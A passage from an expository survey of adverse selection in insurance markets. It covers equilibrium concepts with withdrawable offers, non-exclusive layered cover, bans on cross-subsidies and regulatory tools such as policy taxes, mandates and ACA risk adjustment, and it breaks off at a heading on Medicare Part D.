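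The model fixes the number of insurers, and free entry would disturb its equilibrium. Farinha Luz shows that an outsider facing two insurers' offers could expect a profit, even though those insurers expect none. If the outsider entered, all three would have to offer smaller subsidies on average to reach a new equilibrium.

An attractive property of the random menus is that, as the share of high risks falls towards zero, low risks come close to the 85 they would have in a market without high risks. Under the separate policies, low risks have only 82.8 even if high risks are one in a million.

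### When insurers can withdraw their offers

Charles Wilson proposed a different solution in the 1970s. In his "anticipatory" equilibrium, an insurer considering a new policy expects its rivals to withdraw any policy that would lose money as a result. With 10 per cent high risks, the equilibrium is the best common policy, (87.6, 68.8). Suppose an insurer considers offering (90, 62) to attract only the low risks, earning 0.6 on each. Its rivals would then lose money on the common policy and withdraw it. The high risks would also move to the new policy, and the insurer would lose 8.8 on each of them. It would lose an average of 0.34 per customer, so it does not offer the policy.

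Rothschild and Stiglitz found this appealing but called it a "peculiar halfway house", because insurers respond to a new policy by withdrawing old ones but never by adding any. They also doubted that a single firm in a competitive market would consider how its rivals might react. The equilibrium depends on which reaction insurers expect. If they expect rivals to add policies instead, as Riley proposed, the separate policies are an equilibrium whatever the share of high risks.

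Wilson's common policy is not quite second-best efficient, because each insurer in that model sells a single policy. Miyazaki (1977), in *The Rat Race and Internal Labor Markets*, applied the same notion of equilibrium to employers who offer a set of wage contracts, some of which subsidise others. Spence (1978), in *Product differentiation and performance in insurance markets*, extended it to menus of insurance policies. The result is the best menu in the table, which is second-best efficient in every case. With 10 per cent high risks, it gives them full cover that leaves them with 79.3 and gives low risks (88.3, 66.6). When high risks exceed 26 per cent, the subsidy is zero and the menu is the separate policies.

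These solutions assume the reaction instead of deriving it from insurers' choices. Netzer and Scheuer (2012), in *A Game Theoretic Foundation of Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection*, replace the assumption with a three-stage game. Insurers first post menus of policies. They then see each other's menus and decide whether to leave the market. Finally, customers choose from the remaining menus. An insurer that leaves must withdraw its whole menu. If it could withdraw single policies, it would keep the profitable low-risk policy and drop the loss-making high-risk one, which would end the cross-subsidy.

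If insurers can leave at no cost, the game has far too many equilibria. With 30 per cent high risks, for example, one insurer could sell only full cover that leaves the customer with 64, earning 6 on each high risk while low risks stay uninsured. Two other insurers post the separate policies and then withdraw them, but would keep them on offer if anyone else tried to compete. This threat is credible because the separate policies break even whatever else is for sale. With so many high risks, any allocation that is incentive compatible, individually rational and affordable can be an equilibrium.

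A small cost of leaving removes all of these equilibria except the one with the best menu. The two insurers in the example would no longer post policies they expected to withdraw. But the small cost does not stop insurers from withdrawing when a rival attracts away their low risks. With 10 per cent high risks, an insurer that kept offering the best menu would lose 9.3 on every remaining high risk, so leaving would be cheaper. If leaving is too expensive, however, the threat to withdraw is not credible and the original problem returns.

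In *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for the Wilson Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Mimra and Wambach (2011) let insurers withdraw individual policies in rounds, which continue until a round passes without a withdrawal. This gives an insurer a reason to keep its loss-making high-risk policy. If it withdrew the policy, its rivals would withdraw their own high-risk policies in the next round, and it could end up with high-risk customers on its low-risk policy. This would not work with a fixed number of rounds, because each insurer would drop its loss-making policy in the last one.

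Insurers in this game must also post latent policies. Without them, a deviator could offer a cream-skimming policy to make its rivals withdraw theirs, then withdraw that policy too and sell everyone a profitable common policy. The latent policies prevent this by drawing away the low risks. The best menu is an equilibrium, but so are some outcomes in which insurers make profits, offering better policies only to withdraw them. Mimra and Wambach show that if new insurers can enter, the best menu is the only equilibrium outcome.

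The timing of withdrawal also matters. In a game that Martin Hellwig studied in 1987, insurers may refuse to honour a policy after customers have chosen it. Wilson's common policy survives in this game if each insurer offers a single policy. If insurers could offer several, the best menu would not survive, because an insurer could wait for high risks to reveal themselves by their choice and then cancel their policy.

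The case for an efficient outcome without a regulator therefore requires that insurers can withdraw their offers, at a small cost, after seeing their rivals' offers but before customers sign. If posted offers are binding, Farinha Luz's random menus are the better prediction, and they are inefficient whenever there are few high-risk customers.

### Insurers that take prices as given

Bisin and Gottardi's price-taking market avoids the existence problem in another way. Each type has its own market, with a price for every possible policy. Insurers won't offer a policy in the low-risk market if high risks would prefer it to what they can buy in their own. With 10 per cent high risks, the common policy (87.6, 68.8) is worth 79.8 to a high risk, who gets only 70 in the high-risk market, so nobody offers it. An insurer in Rothschild and Stiglitz's market could launch that policy and change what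 both groups buy, whereas a price-taking insurer treats what high risks buy as given.

The separate policies are therefore the equilibrium whatever the share of high-risk customers, even when they are so few that a cross-subsidy would benefit everyone.

Bisin and Gottardi compare this inefficiency to pollution and propose a similar remedy. An insurer would have to buy the right to sell policies in the low-risk market, as a factory might have to buy pollution rights. High risks would sell it their own rights to trade there, at a price set by competition. If 10 per cent of customers were high risks and this led to the best menu, insurers would spend about 1.03 on rights for each low risk, and each high risk would receive 9.26. These payments would have the same effect as a cross-subsidy, but no insurer would sell a policy at a loss.

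With such rights, equilibria always exist and are second-best efficient. But insurers would have no reason to buy the rights voluntarily, because an insurer that sold low-risk policies without them could undercut the rest. Bisin and Gottardi therefore require a regulator to check that every insurer in the low-risk market holds enough rights for the policies it sells.

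## Customers who can buy from several firms at once

Many insurers cannot stop their customers from buying more cover elsewhere. In *Regulating Insurance Markets*, Attar, Mariotti and Salanié (2021) report that about a quarter of Americans with term life insurance hold more than one such policy, and that in 2013 about five million people in the United Kingdom held six million annuities.

The separate policies of the last section no longer work when customers can buy from several insurers. A high-risk customer can buy the cheap policy, which covers 16.2, and get the other 58.8 from a second insurer at her own fair price of 0.40 per unit. She ends up with 73.2 for certain instead of 70, and the first insurer expects to lose 3.2 on her. If four insurers sell the cheap policy, she can buy all four, top up the cover, and end up with 83.0. Low cover therefore no longer signals low risk, because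 the buyer of a small policy may be a high-risk customer who holds several.

An insurer still knows how much cover it has sold each customer, because each policy names its beneficiary. It can limit how much it sells her, but not how much she buys in total.

### Pricing each layer at the cost of its buyers

Suppose insurers all charged the same price per unit and let customers buy any amount up to their full loss of 75. With 10 per cent high risks, the average probability of a loss is 0.22, but insurers would have to charge about 0.229 to break even, because high risks would buy 75 units and low risks only 49. This price would not last, because an insurer could offer each customer at most 49 units at 0.225. Everyone would take the offer, and the insurer would profit because its average cost per unit is 0.22 when both groups buy the same amount. High risks would buy their other 26 units from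 its rivals, which would lose money. Attar and colleagues compare such capped offers to the limit orders that traders place on financial markets.

To find an outcome that does last, let low risks end up with total cover $Q_L$ for total premium $T_L$, and high risks with $Q_H$ and $T_H$. High risks value cover more, so $Q_H$ is at least $Q_L$. If no new insurer can profit by selling extra policies, then

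$$T_L\le 0.22\,Q_L \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_H-T_L\le 0.40\,(Q_H-Q_L).$$

If the first condition failed, an entrant could sell $Q_L$ slightly more cheaply and profit even if everybody bought it. If the second failed, an entrant could sell the difference to high risks, who would add it to the cover that low risks buy. The insurers' total profit per customer is

$$\big(T_L-0.22\,Q_L\big)+0.1\,\big[(T_H-T_L)-0.40\,(Q_H-Q_L)\big].$$

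Neither part of the profit can be positive, and insurers will not accept an overall loss, so both parts are zero. Low risks must get the amount they most prefer at 0.22 per unit, and high risks must get the additional amount they most prefer at 0.40 per unit. Otherwise, an entrant could sell them those amounts.

Low risks therefore choose $Q$ to maximise

$$0.8\sqrt{100-0.22Q}+0.2\sqrt{25+0.78Q},$$

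which gives 56.2 units for a premium of 12.4. High risks buy the same basic layer and add 18.8 units at 0.40, for another 7.5. This gives them full cover and leaves them with 80.1. On the basic layer, insurers earn 1.1 on each low risk and lose 10.1 on each high risk, so they break even. They also break even on the second layer, which only high risks buy.

With more than two types, the same reasoning adds a layer for each type that wants more cover than the one before. If $c_j$ is the cost per unit of serving type $j$, and higher types want more cover, the layer that ends with type $i$ costs

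$$\bar c_i=E[\,c_j\mid j\ge i\,]$$

per unit, which is the average cost of everyone who buys it. Gerald Jaynes described this allocation in 1978, and Martin Hellwig and Lawrence Glosten studied it further in 1988 and 1994.

The table compares it with the outcomes of the last section. Each figure is the certain wealth that the customer would like equally well.

| | Low risks, 10% high | High risks, 10% high | Low risks, 30% high | High risks, 30% high |
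|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 82.84 | 70.00 | 82.84 | 70.00 |
| Full cover for all at average cost | 83.50 | 83.50 | 80.50 | 80.50 |
| Best common policy | 83.69 | 79.85 | 82.01 | 72.27 |
| Best menu with a cross-subsidy | 83.73 | 79.26 | 82.84 | 70.00 |
| Layered cover | 83.69 | 80.12 | 82.01 | 74.12 |

Low risks get what the best common policy would give them, and high risks do slightly better because they can top it up. When high risks make up 10 per cent of the market, both groups prefer layered cover to the separate policies. At 30 per cent, low risks lose 0.8 from layered cover and high risks gain 4.1. Because low risks share the basic layer with high risks, they are better off with layered cover only if high risks make up less than about 19 per cent of the market.

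Layering also changes what an insurer sees in its own records. Buyers of the 19-unit policy have a loss 40 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for buyers of the 56-unit policy. Yet across the whole market, customers with more total cover are riskier. Attar and colleagues therefore warn that testing for adverse selection with one firm's data can lead to the wrong conclusion. They suggest comparing the price of each further unit of cover with the loss rate of the customers whose total cover includes that unit.

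### What a planner can still do

The entry argument above comes from *The Social Costs of Side Trading*, in which Mariotti and colleagues apply it to a planner who offers a schedule of cover and premiums. Customers may refuse the schedule or add policies from private firms, so it must leave entrants no way to make a profit. Layered cover is the only allocation that meets this requirement without running a deficit.

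The threat of entry prevents the planner from redistributing between types. Suppose the planner tried to give everyone full cover for 16.5. High risks would gain 3.4 compared with layered cover, and low risks would lose only 0.2. But an entrant could offer 56.2 units at slightly more than 0.22 each. Low risks would prefer this offer to the planner's policy, and the entrant would profit even if high risks bought it too. The planner would be left with customers who cost more than they pay.

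The allocation is also not second-best efficient. A planner who could monitor every purchase would sell each low risk another 1.2 units at 0.20 and leave high risks' cover unchanged. High risks would still prefer their own full cover if they could not combine the improved low-risk policy with anything else. Without monitoring, they would buy the extra units as well, and the seller would lose money.

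In the example, the planner has to forgo a gain worth only 0.02 to each low risk. With 30 per cent high risks, the gain is worth 0.36. Mariotti and colleagues call the layered allocation third-best, meaning that a planner who observes neither types nor trades cannot make everyone better off. The allocation is also second-best only in special cases, such as when values are private.

### Why simultaneous offers rarely reach it

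The entry argument does not explain how existing insurers would arrive at the layered allocation. The natural game to study is the usual one, in which insurers offer menus simultaneously, except that the customer may now buy a policy from each insurer.

In 2014, Attar, Mariotti and Salanié proved that with two types any pure equilibrium of this game gives the layered allocation, and that such an equilibrium exists only if low risks would buy nothing at the average cost. In the example, a low risk without insurance would pay at most one third per unit for her first unit of cover. The average cost reaches one third when two thirds of customers are high risks, so the market has no pure equilibrium below that share, and low risks go uninsured above it.

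The reason is a deviation that Attar and colleagues call lemon dropping. On each unit of the basic layer, an insurer earns 0.02 from a low-risk customer and loses 0.18 on a high-risk one. In equilibrium, customers must be able to buy the whole basic layer even if any one insurer withdraws, because an indispensable insurer would raise its price.

An insurer can exploit this by continuing to sell basic cover to low risks and adding a second policy, the 18.8-unit top-up, at slightly less than 0.40 per unit. High risks now buy their basic cover from its rivals and only the top-up from this insurer. It keeps its profit on low risks and loses almost nothing on high risks. The rivals are left with the high risks' basic cover, so the original arrangement cannot last.

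Lemon dropping requires an insurer to offer two separate policies. Attar, Mariotti and Salanié ruled it out in *On Competitive Nonlinear Pricing* (2019) by allowing only schedules on which each further unit costs at least as much as the one before, but this made an equilibrium even harder to sustain. Competition forces profits to zero, yet firms' offers at each price below the highest add up to exactly what the customers need, so each firm is indispensable and could gain by raising its price. With any finite number of customer types, an equilibrium therefore exists only if every type except the most costly to serve stays out of the market.

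### Competing market makers

Bruno Biais, David Martimort and Jean-Charles Rochet had reached a more encouraging result in 2000. They studied market makers, who are dealers that post prices for trading a security. Their customer is a trader who wants to reduce her risk but may also know something about the security's value. The dealers cannot tell whether she is trading to reduce risk or to profit from what she knows, and their cost depends on what she knows.

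With a continuous range of types, this market has an equilibrium in which every dealer posts the same schedule, and the price rises with the quantity. The trader saves money by splitting her order equally, so she needs every dealer and each earns a profit. As the number of dealers grows, the combined schedule approaches the layered one.

A dealer might try to raise its profit by replacing part of its curved schedule with a straight line between the same end points. If the trader's purchases stayed the same, the dealer would earn more. But the change raises the price of an extra unit at the lower end of that part and lowers it at the upper end. The dealer therefore sells less to the types that are cheaper to serve and more to the costlier ones, who also move purchases from its rivals. These shifts discourage the change, but not when there are only a few distinct types, because dealers can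 then adjust their schedules between the quantities those types buy.

Biais and colleagues also assume that some types have nothing to gain from trade. Attar and colleagues show that equilibria of this kind always leave some types out of the market. The assumption made by Biais and colleagues does not suit insurance, where every risk-averse customer would buy full cover at her own fair price. The result therefore depends on details of the model that would be hard to check in practice.

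A weaker way to restore an equilibrium is to let firms randomise. An equilibrium then always exists, but in the only case that Attar and colleagues describe, the outcome does not approach the layered allocation even with many sellers. Another is to accept an approximate equilibrium. When customers' demand does not depend on their wealth, $K$ sellers can divide the layered schedule between them so that none could gain more than an amount proportional to $1/K^2$ by changing its offer. This gain is small when there are many sellers, but it is never zero.

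### Building the layers in an ascending auction

Firms do better if they can see and answer each other's offers. In *Entry-Proofness and Discriminatory Pricing under Adverse Selection*, Attar, Mariotti and Salanié (2021) propose an auction that builds the schedule from the lowest price up. An auctioneer calls out prices in rising steps. At each price, every firm publicly states the most it will sell to a customer at that price, and it cannot withdraw the offer. When the auction ends, customers buy what they want, starting with the cheapest units.

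Suppose the price rises by 0.01 at a time in the insurance example. Firms offer nothing up to 0.22. At 0.23 they share equally the 48.4 units that low risks want at that price. They offer nothing more until 0.41, when they offer as much as anyone wants. As the steps get smaller, the basic layer grows towards 56.2 units at 0.22, and the price of the top-up approaches 0.40. (The proof assumes that demand does not depend on wealth, so the insurance example only illustrates it.)

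If a firm offered less at 0.23, hoping to sell at 0.24, its rivals would see the unmet demand and respond, so the firm would have to share that demand with them. In the simultaneous game, though, the firm could move its offer to a higher price before anyone noticed. Offering more at 0.23 doesn't help either, because low risks don't need the extra units and only high risks would buy them.

Attar and colleagues find that, even with only two firms, the layered allocation is essentially the only equilibrium outcome as the price steps shrink. This requires that what customers buy at one price does not depend on higher-priced offers they would never take. Otherwise, customers could punish a firm for changing an offer that does not affect them.

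### A ban on cross-subsidies between contracts

An auction requires the whole market to trade in a new way. In *Regulating Insurance Markets*, Attar and colleagues instead let firms keep posting their menus simultaneously and customers combine policies as they like, and add a single rule. If a firm breaks even or makes a profit overall but loses money on any policy it sold, the regulator confiscates any profit and fines the firm.

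The rule forbids using the profit on one policy to cover a loss on another, but it allows cross-subsidies between types within a policy. Every customer pays 0.22 per unit for basic cover, so low risks subsidise high risks, and the policy as a whole breaks even.

In lemon dropping, the insurer earns its profit on basic cover for low risks. It must sell the top-up below 0.40 to draw high risks away from its basic policy, because at 0.40 or more they have no reason to prefer the top-up to what they already have. Only high risks buy the top-up, so any price below 0.40 loses money and brings the penalty. The insurer could still sell one policy to both types, but that cannot earn a profit either, because low risks can already buy all the cover they want at 0.22.

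With the ban in place, a symmetric pure equilibrium can produce only the layered allocation. Firms compete for each layer separately, so every policy they sell costs either 0.22 or 0.40 per unit. If a firm charged more than that for a layer, a rival could offer the same cover for slightly less. For the reasons given above, a planner who observes neither customers' types nor their trades cannot make everyone better off.

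An equilibrium must also withstand cream-skimming, which the ban does not prevent because a cream-skimming policy is profitable by itself. Suppose an insurer offers 45 units for 9.2. Low risks value this policy at 84.3 and switch to it, and the insurer earns 0.2 on each. If a high risk took the policy and could add cover only at 0.40 per unit, she would end up with 78.8, so she stays with the basic policy. But if she can also buy 30 units at 0.22 each, she ends up with 84.2, so she takes the new policy too. The insurer then loses 8.8 on her, more than the 1.8 it earns on the nine low risks it attracts for each high risk.

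Firms must therefore keep latent contracts on offer to deter cream-skimmers. Attar and colleagues find that one latent contract defeats every cream-skimming policy large enough to attract low risks by itself, and they add a second against smaller policies that low risks would combine with other cover. In the square-root example, their formula for the first contract gives 173 units of cover for a premium of 54. A high risk who added it to the basic layer would have 34 without a loss and 187 after one, which is worth the same to her as a certain 80.1. If she could instead combine the latent contract with the cream-skimmer's 45 units for a premium of 9.2, the combination would be worth 80.9 to her. She would therefore buy from the cream-skimmer, and the firm that sold her the latent contract would lose 15.

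Any equilibrium under the ban must let high risks buy enough cover to profit from an accident, which is a strange thing for an insurance market to depend on. Attar and colleagues prove that high risks must be able to buy a combination of policies that they like as much as their equilibrium cover, but at which another unit of cover is worth no more than 0.22 to them. At full cover another unit is worth 0.40, so the combination must insure them for more than their loss. The result therefore fits life insurance, where no measured loss limits the payout, better than property insurance that pays only for uncovered losses.

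The equilibrium that Attar and colleagues construct also requires enough insurers. Each of $n$ insurers offers $1/(n-1)$ of the basic layer, so customers can do without any one of them. High-risk customers must prefer buying $n-1$ pieces and a top-up to buying all $n$ pieces. In the example, this takes at least 45 insurers, but fewer are needed when the two groups' risks are further apart.

They prove that an equilibrium exists when customers share a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that their willingness to bear a given risk does not depend on their wealth, and in some cases where low-risk customers are more risk-averse than high-risk ones. The square-root function is in neither class, so the theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium for it, though one may exist.

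Two further conditions apply if free entry must leave at least one insurer without customers. The basic layer must be larger than the top-up, and high risks must not prefer two basic policies to their equilibrium cover. The example meets the first condition but not the second, because two basic policies are worth 89.3 to high risks, more than their equilibrium cover. The argument that an equilibrium is unique is therefore stronger than the argument that one will exist in a given market.

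### Letting customers decide what insurers learn

Jaynes originally proposed that insurers share information instead. Those selling the basic layer would tell each other who had bought it, so that high risks could not buy it twice, while other insurers sold the top-up in secret. Hellwig pointed out that an insurer in the sharing group could secretly offer a cream-skimming policy and refuse any customer who tried to combine it with the basic layer, because its rivals would keep telling it who had bought from them. He proposed letting insurers decide what to share after seeing each other's offers.

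Kosenko, Stiglitz and Yun (2022), in *Bilateral Information Disclosure in Adverse Selection Markets with Nonexclusive Competition*, solve the problem without such reactions by using information from customers. Insurers selling the basic layer cancel a customer's policy if her known purchases exceed 56.2 units. Each also reports what it knows about her to every insurer except those she has named as her own. Other firms sell unlimited cover at 0.40 per unit and report nothing.

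Suppose a high-risk customer tries to buy 28.1 units of basic cover from each of three insurers, A, B and C. She tells A only about B, B only about C, and C only about A. Because she did not mention C to A, A reports its own sale and B's to C. C then knows she has bought 84.3 units and cancels the policy it sold her. Kosenko and colleagues prove that no other pattern of partial disclosure lets her exceed the limit.

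The same rule makes cream-skimming unprofitable. Suppose the cream-skimmer sells 45 units for 9.2 on condition that the customer has no other insurance. A high risk buys this policy and another 11.2 units of basic cover from B. She tells B about the cream-skimmer, so B does not report her to the cream-skimmer, which then cannot enforce its condition. After secretly buying 18.8 more units at 0.40 each, she has 80.8, more than the 80.1 she would otherwise have. The cream-skimmer therefore attracts high risks and loses money.

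The system works because information about purchases reaches only some insurers. If all insurers learned about every purchase, they could enforce exclusive contracts, and the problems described in the last section would return. High-risk customers would buy too much basic cover if no insurer learned anything.

Kosenko and colleagues make weaker assumptions about preferences than the proof for the ban requires. They don't assume that risk aversion is constant or that high-risk customers always value extra cover more than low-risk customers do. Customers in their model can also defeat a cream-skimmer without insuring for more than their loss. But they make stronger assumptions about information. Customers can show a policy they have bought but cannot prove that they have not bought one, since such proof would make exclusivity enforceable. Customers must also tell the truth when they gain nothing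 by hiding it, and insurers must be able to cancel policies after comparing reports.

In the main theorem, a deviating firm can offer only one policy, which rules out lemon dropping. An extension allows several policies and has insurers disclose prices as well as quantities. Attar and colleagues object to such models because insurers that can share information and cancel policies have much of the power that non-exclusive contracting is supposed to remove. They also doubt that a firm could keep its policies secret from rivals while letting customers know about them. The regulator in their own model needs to know only the total profit on each policy, but their equilibrium requires firms to keep offering latent contracts that would lose money if anyone bought them.

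The two groups also disagree about how much a planner could do. Kosenko and colleagues assume that the planner cannot prevent secret sales at 0.40 per unit but does not face entrants selling cheaper cover. The planner can then make low risks buy more than 56.2 units at 0.22, which increases the subsidy to high risks. In the example, it could choose any outcome from the layered allocation to full cover for everyone. Full cover would leave both types with 83.5, whereas the layered allocation leaves low risks with 83.7 and high risks with 80.1. Mariotti and colleagues rule out all but the layered allocation, because an entrant would sell low risks the smaller amount they prefer. A government could therefore redistribute through insurance only if it could keep such entrants out or make the larger purchase compulsory.

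## What a regulator can do, what it must know, and how it has worked

Unlike insurers, a regulator can tax policies, make everyone buy cover and order insurers to pay one another, though it cannot see customers' types any better than insurers can. The effects of these powers depend on what the regulator can observe and on how insurers adapt.

### Taxes on policies

Crocker and Snow (1985) proved in *The efficiency of competitive equilibria in insurance markets with asymmetric information* that the best menu under exclusive contracts is always second-best efficient, but insurers with binding offers may not sustain its cross-subsidy. In a companion paper of the same year, Crocker and Snow let the government carry the cross-subsidy by taxing the policy that low risks buy and using the money to subsidise the policy that high risks buy. *Adverse Selection in Insurance* (2023), a survey of the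 field, notes that this has the same effect as taxing people by type, which the government cannot do directly.

Taxing low-risk customers can leave them better off, even though they already have too little cover. In the square-root example with 10 per cent high risks, a tax of 1.03 on each low-risk policy pays for a subsidy of 9.26 on each high-risk policy. As with a cross-subsidy inside a menu, high risks are then less tempted by the low-risk policy, so insurers can raise its cover from 16 units to 53. The extra cover is worth more to low risks than the tax they pay. Taxing high-risk policies to subsidise low-risk ones would make high risks keener to switch, and insurers would have to cut the cover on the low-risk policy further.

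The tax also gives this market a pure equilibrium, which it otherwise lacks. With the subsidy, the high-risk policy breaks even, so no insurer gains by dropping it. An insurer that tried to attract everyone with full cover would owe the tax on each policy and could leave its customers with at most 82.5, so low risks would keep their current policy, which is worth 83.7 to them.

The government must observe the premium and cover of every policy and make sure that nobody holds two. It must also tie the subsidy to the premium as well as the cover. If any full-cover policy qualified for the subsidy, an insurer could sell full cover to everybody for 10. Its claims would average 16.5 per customer, but after the subsidy it would make a profit of 2.8 per customer, and the government would collect no tax.

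A regulator must know about the population to set the rates, though some mistakes do little harm. A tax of 0.56, about half the best rate, would still leave high risks with 75 and low risks with a policy worth 83.5. A mistake about the share of high risks does more harm. If they made up 20 per cent of customers instead of 10, the original rates would collect 0.82 per customer and pay out 1.85. Bisin and Gottardi's tradable rights avoid this problem because the market sets their price. If high risks exceed about 26 per cent of customers, the untaxed market is already second-best efficient, so a tax can help one group only by hurting the other.

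### Compulsory cover at a common premium

A mandate needs less information. The government orders everyone to buy full cover at one premium, equal to the average cost. High risks always gain from this. Whether low risks gain depends on what they could buy before. The table shows how a mandate changes each group's position in the example, again measured in certain wealth.

| Market before the mandate | Low risks, 10% high | High risks, 10% high | Low risks, 30% high | High risks, 30% high |
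|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | +0.66 | +13.50 | −2.34 | +10.50 |
| Best menu with a cross-subsidy | −0.23 | +4.24 | −2.34 | +10.50 |
| Layered cover | −0.19 | +3.38 | −1.51 | +6.38 |

Compared with the separate policies, the mandate makes both groups better off if high risks make up less than about 14 per cent of customers. Low risks had only 16 units of cover, so they value the rest enough to pay a premium above their own fair rate.

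When customers can buy from several firms, the same mandate hurts low-risk customers. In the layered allocation, they already choose to buy 56 units at the average cost of 0.22, and the mandate makes them buy another 19 at that price, which is more than the extra units are worth to them. A mandate for 50 units would change nothing, because everyone already buys more than that.

*Adverse Selection in Insurance* reports that estimates of a mandate's benefits also depend on which equilibrium the researcher assumes. An estimate that starts from the separate policies will overstate the benefit if insurers already cross-subsidise or customers already combine policies.

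A partial mandate can do better than a full one. Attar and colleagues cite several papers, including one by Crocker and Snow, in which compulsory basic cover with private top-ups leads to a second-best outcome. In the example, the government would make everyone buy 51.4 units at 0.22 each. Insurers would then compete to sell the rest at fair premiums under exclusive contracts. High risks would top up to full cover at 0.40 per unit, and low risks would buy another 1.8 units at 0.20. This is exactly the best menu, because each low risk pays 1.03 more than she costs on the basic cover and each high risk pays 9.26 less. But the government has to know how much basic cover to require, and private insurers still have to stop high risks from buying several of the small top-ups.

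If they can't, Mariotti and colleagues propose that the state sell voluntary basic cover, in any amount up to 56.2 units at 0.22 per unit, and that private insurers sell the top-up. The state has to know the average risk and how much cover low-risk people want at that price. It must also keep track of what it has sold to each person, but it doesn't need to know who is high-risk or what anyone buys elsewhere. Combining public and private cover is common. About 95 per cent of people in France add private health cover to the compulsory public scheme, according to Attar and colleagues.

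How customers buy cover also matters for subsidies. *Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* (2022) finds that the lessons for a market with two tiers change if customers buy cover in layers instead of choosing one tier.

Actual mandates do not always address the problem in these models. Bet On It's *A Closer Look at Adverse Selection and Mandatory Insurance* points out that compulsory car insurance is mainly meant to bring in high-risk drivers, whereas the theory predicts that low-risk drivers will be underinsured. Governments often subsidise high-risk drivers' premiums too, because insurers can recognise these drivers and do not want to insure them at a loss. If insurers can tell who is risky, hidden types cannot be the reason for the mandate. There may be another reason, such as protecting people whom drivers injure, but it needs a separate argument.

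### Rules against cream-skimming

A regulator can restrict what insurers sell instead of telling customers what to buy. In *Regulating Insurance Markets*, the regulator bans cross-subsidies between policies. *Constrained Efficiency with Adverse Selection* proposes a "universal service" requirement, under which an insurer may introduce a new contract only if it benefits every type of customer. The regulator would therefore reject the policy (88, 69), which only low risks prefer to full cover for 16.5. Under suitable assumptions, a market with this rule has an equilibrium.

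*Adverse Selection in Insurance* describes a related result by Dosis, in which each insurer must offer every possible contract under a price cap. Without the cap, an insurer could comply with the rule and still drive away high-risk customers by overpricing the contracts they want.

Under these rules, the regulator can easily approve a policy with more cover for a lower premium. But a policy with less cover for a lower premium benefits some buyers and not others, so to judge it the regulator would have to know how every type of buyer weighs cover against premium.

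### Transfers between insurers

Risk adjustment leaves insurers free to compete but changes what each customer costs them. In the United States, insurers that sell health coverage to individuals and small firms under the Affordable Care Act may not charge sick people more. The government therefore collects money from insurers whose customers are healthier than average and gives it to those whose customers are sicker.

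Each customer gets a risk score based on her age, sex and recorded diagnoses. In outline, insurer $i$ receives, per member,

$$T_i \;=\; 0.86\,\bar P\left(\frac{R_i}{\bar R}-\frac{A_i}{\bar A}\right),$$

where $\bar P$ is the average premium in the state, $R_i$ is the average risk score of the insurer's members, and $A_i$ measures what it may charge for permitted reasons such as age and more generous cover. Bars denote state averages. The full formula also corrects for local costs and for the extra care that people use when their cover is generous. The factor of 0.86 leaves out administrative costs that do not vary with claims.

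Suppose the average premium is \$600 a month, and an insurer's members have risk scores 20 per cent below average, while its permitted premiums are only 5 per cent below average. The insurer pays \$77 a month for each member. Without this payment, it would gain from attracting healthy people.

Perfect risk adjustment would turn a market with common values into one with private values. In the insurance example, the transfers could make every customer cost 0.229 per unit of cover, the price at which the transfers balance. The cream-skimming policy (88, 69) provides 56 units of cover for a premium of 12. With the transfers, it would lose 0.8 on each low-risk customer instead of earning 0.8.

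Even so, the outcome would not be second-best efficient. At 0.229 per unit, low risks would buy 49 units and have cover worth 83.2, while high risks would buy full cover and have 82.8. Both groups would prefer compulsory full cover, which would leave everyone with 83.5. The transfers stop insurers from competing for low risks, but low risks still buy less cover because the price is above the cost of insuring them.

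The scheme moves large sums between insurers. The *Summary Report on Individual and Small Group Market Risk Adjustment Transfers* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the scheme, puts transfers for 2025 at 9.0 per cent of premiums overall, with 11.0 per cent in the individual market and 3.9 per cent in the small-group market. *Insurers owe \$11.2B in 2025 ACA risk-adjustment charges* (Becker's, 2026) puts the total charged to insurers at \$11.2 billion. Blue Shield of California alone received about \$1.4 billion in the state's individual market.

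In the individual market, the money went from insurers with low claims to insurers with high claims, as intended. The quarter of insurers with the lowest claims paid an average of 13.2 per cent of their premiums, and the quarter with the highest claims received 15.5 per cent. These figures do not show whether insurers have stopped trying to attract healthy people. An insurer that can predict costs better than the formula does can still profit by choosing among people with the same score.

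Insurers also supply the data. In the individual market, risk scores rose by 1.3 per cent in 2025, and the share of members with three or more of the recorded conditions rose from 5.2 to 5.8 per cent, up from 3.8 per cent in 2019. CMS warns that changes in coding practices can raise the scores, so members may not have become sicker. Under the formula above, an insurer with a tenth of the market could raise its own scores by 5 per cent through more thorough coding and gain about \$23 a month per member, all of it from other insurers. If every insurer did the same, the effort would be wasted because the transfers would not change.

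Honest mistakes spread in the same way. CMS reissued its *Summary Report on Individual and Small Group Market Risk Adjustment Transfers* (2025) for 2024 because a data discrepancy affected 69 markets in 43 states and the District of Columbia. It later adjusted that year's transfers again, using error rates from its audits. In Horst and Moreno-Bromberg's model, the firms' risks are known, so the transfers need no such audits.

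In Medicare Advantage, taxpayers pay private insurers to cover older Americans, and they pay more when risk scores are higher. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that a person's risk score is 6 to 16 per cent higher in a private plan than it would be in traditional Medicare. The government responds by cutting all the private plans' scores. Wakely's *Summary of 2026 Advance Notice* (2025) gives the cut for 2026 as 5.90 per cent, the smallest the law allows. A uniform cut recovers some money, but it penalises insurers that code modestly and still rewards those that code more than average.

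### Two kinds of risk in a health exchange

People do not know today how healthy they will be in ten years. The ban on charging sick people more insures them against higher premiums if their health worsens, a benefit that the two-type models leave out.

*Equilibria in Health Exchanges* (Handel, Hendel and Whinston, 2015) measured both sides of this trade-off. It used the health records and plan choices of a large employer's staff to estimate each person's health risk and risk aversion. It simulated an exchange in which everyone must buy one of two plans, covering roughly 60 or 90 per cent of medical costs, and insurers compete on price. When insurers could not use health information, the generous plan attracted the sickest people, its price rose, and healthier buyers left until nobody bought it. This happened even when insurers could charge by age.

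The loss from this unravelling was about \$600 per person a year. Letting insurers use some health information in their prices kept the generous plan available to some people, but it exposed everyone to the risk of higher premiums after an illness, a loss about five times as large. The finding supports a ban on health-based pricing, even though the ban causes the adverse selection.

The result depends on judging welfare over people's whole lifetimes. A person who already knows she is healthy may well prefer health-based prices, so the ban does not pass the type-by-type test in the opening section. The employer's staff may also differ from the people who use a public exchange, and the simulated insurers could not redesign their plans to avoid sick people.

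### Random assignment in Medicare Part D

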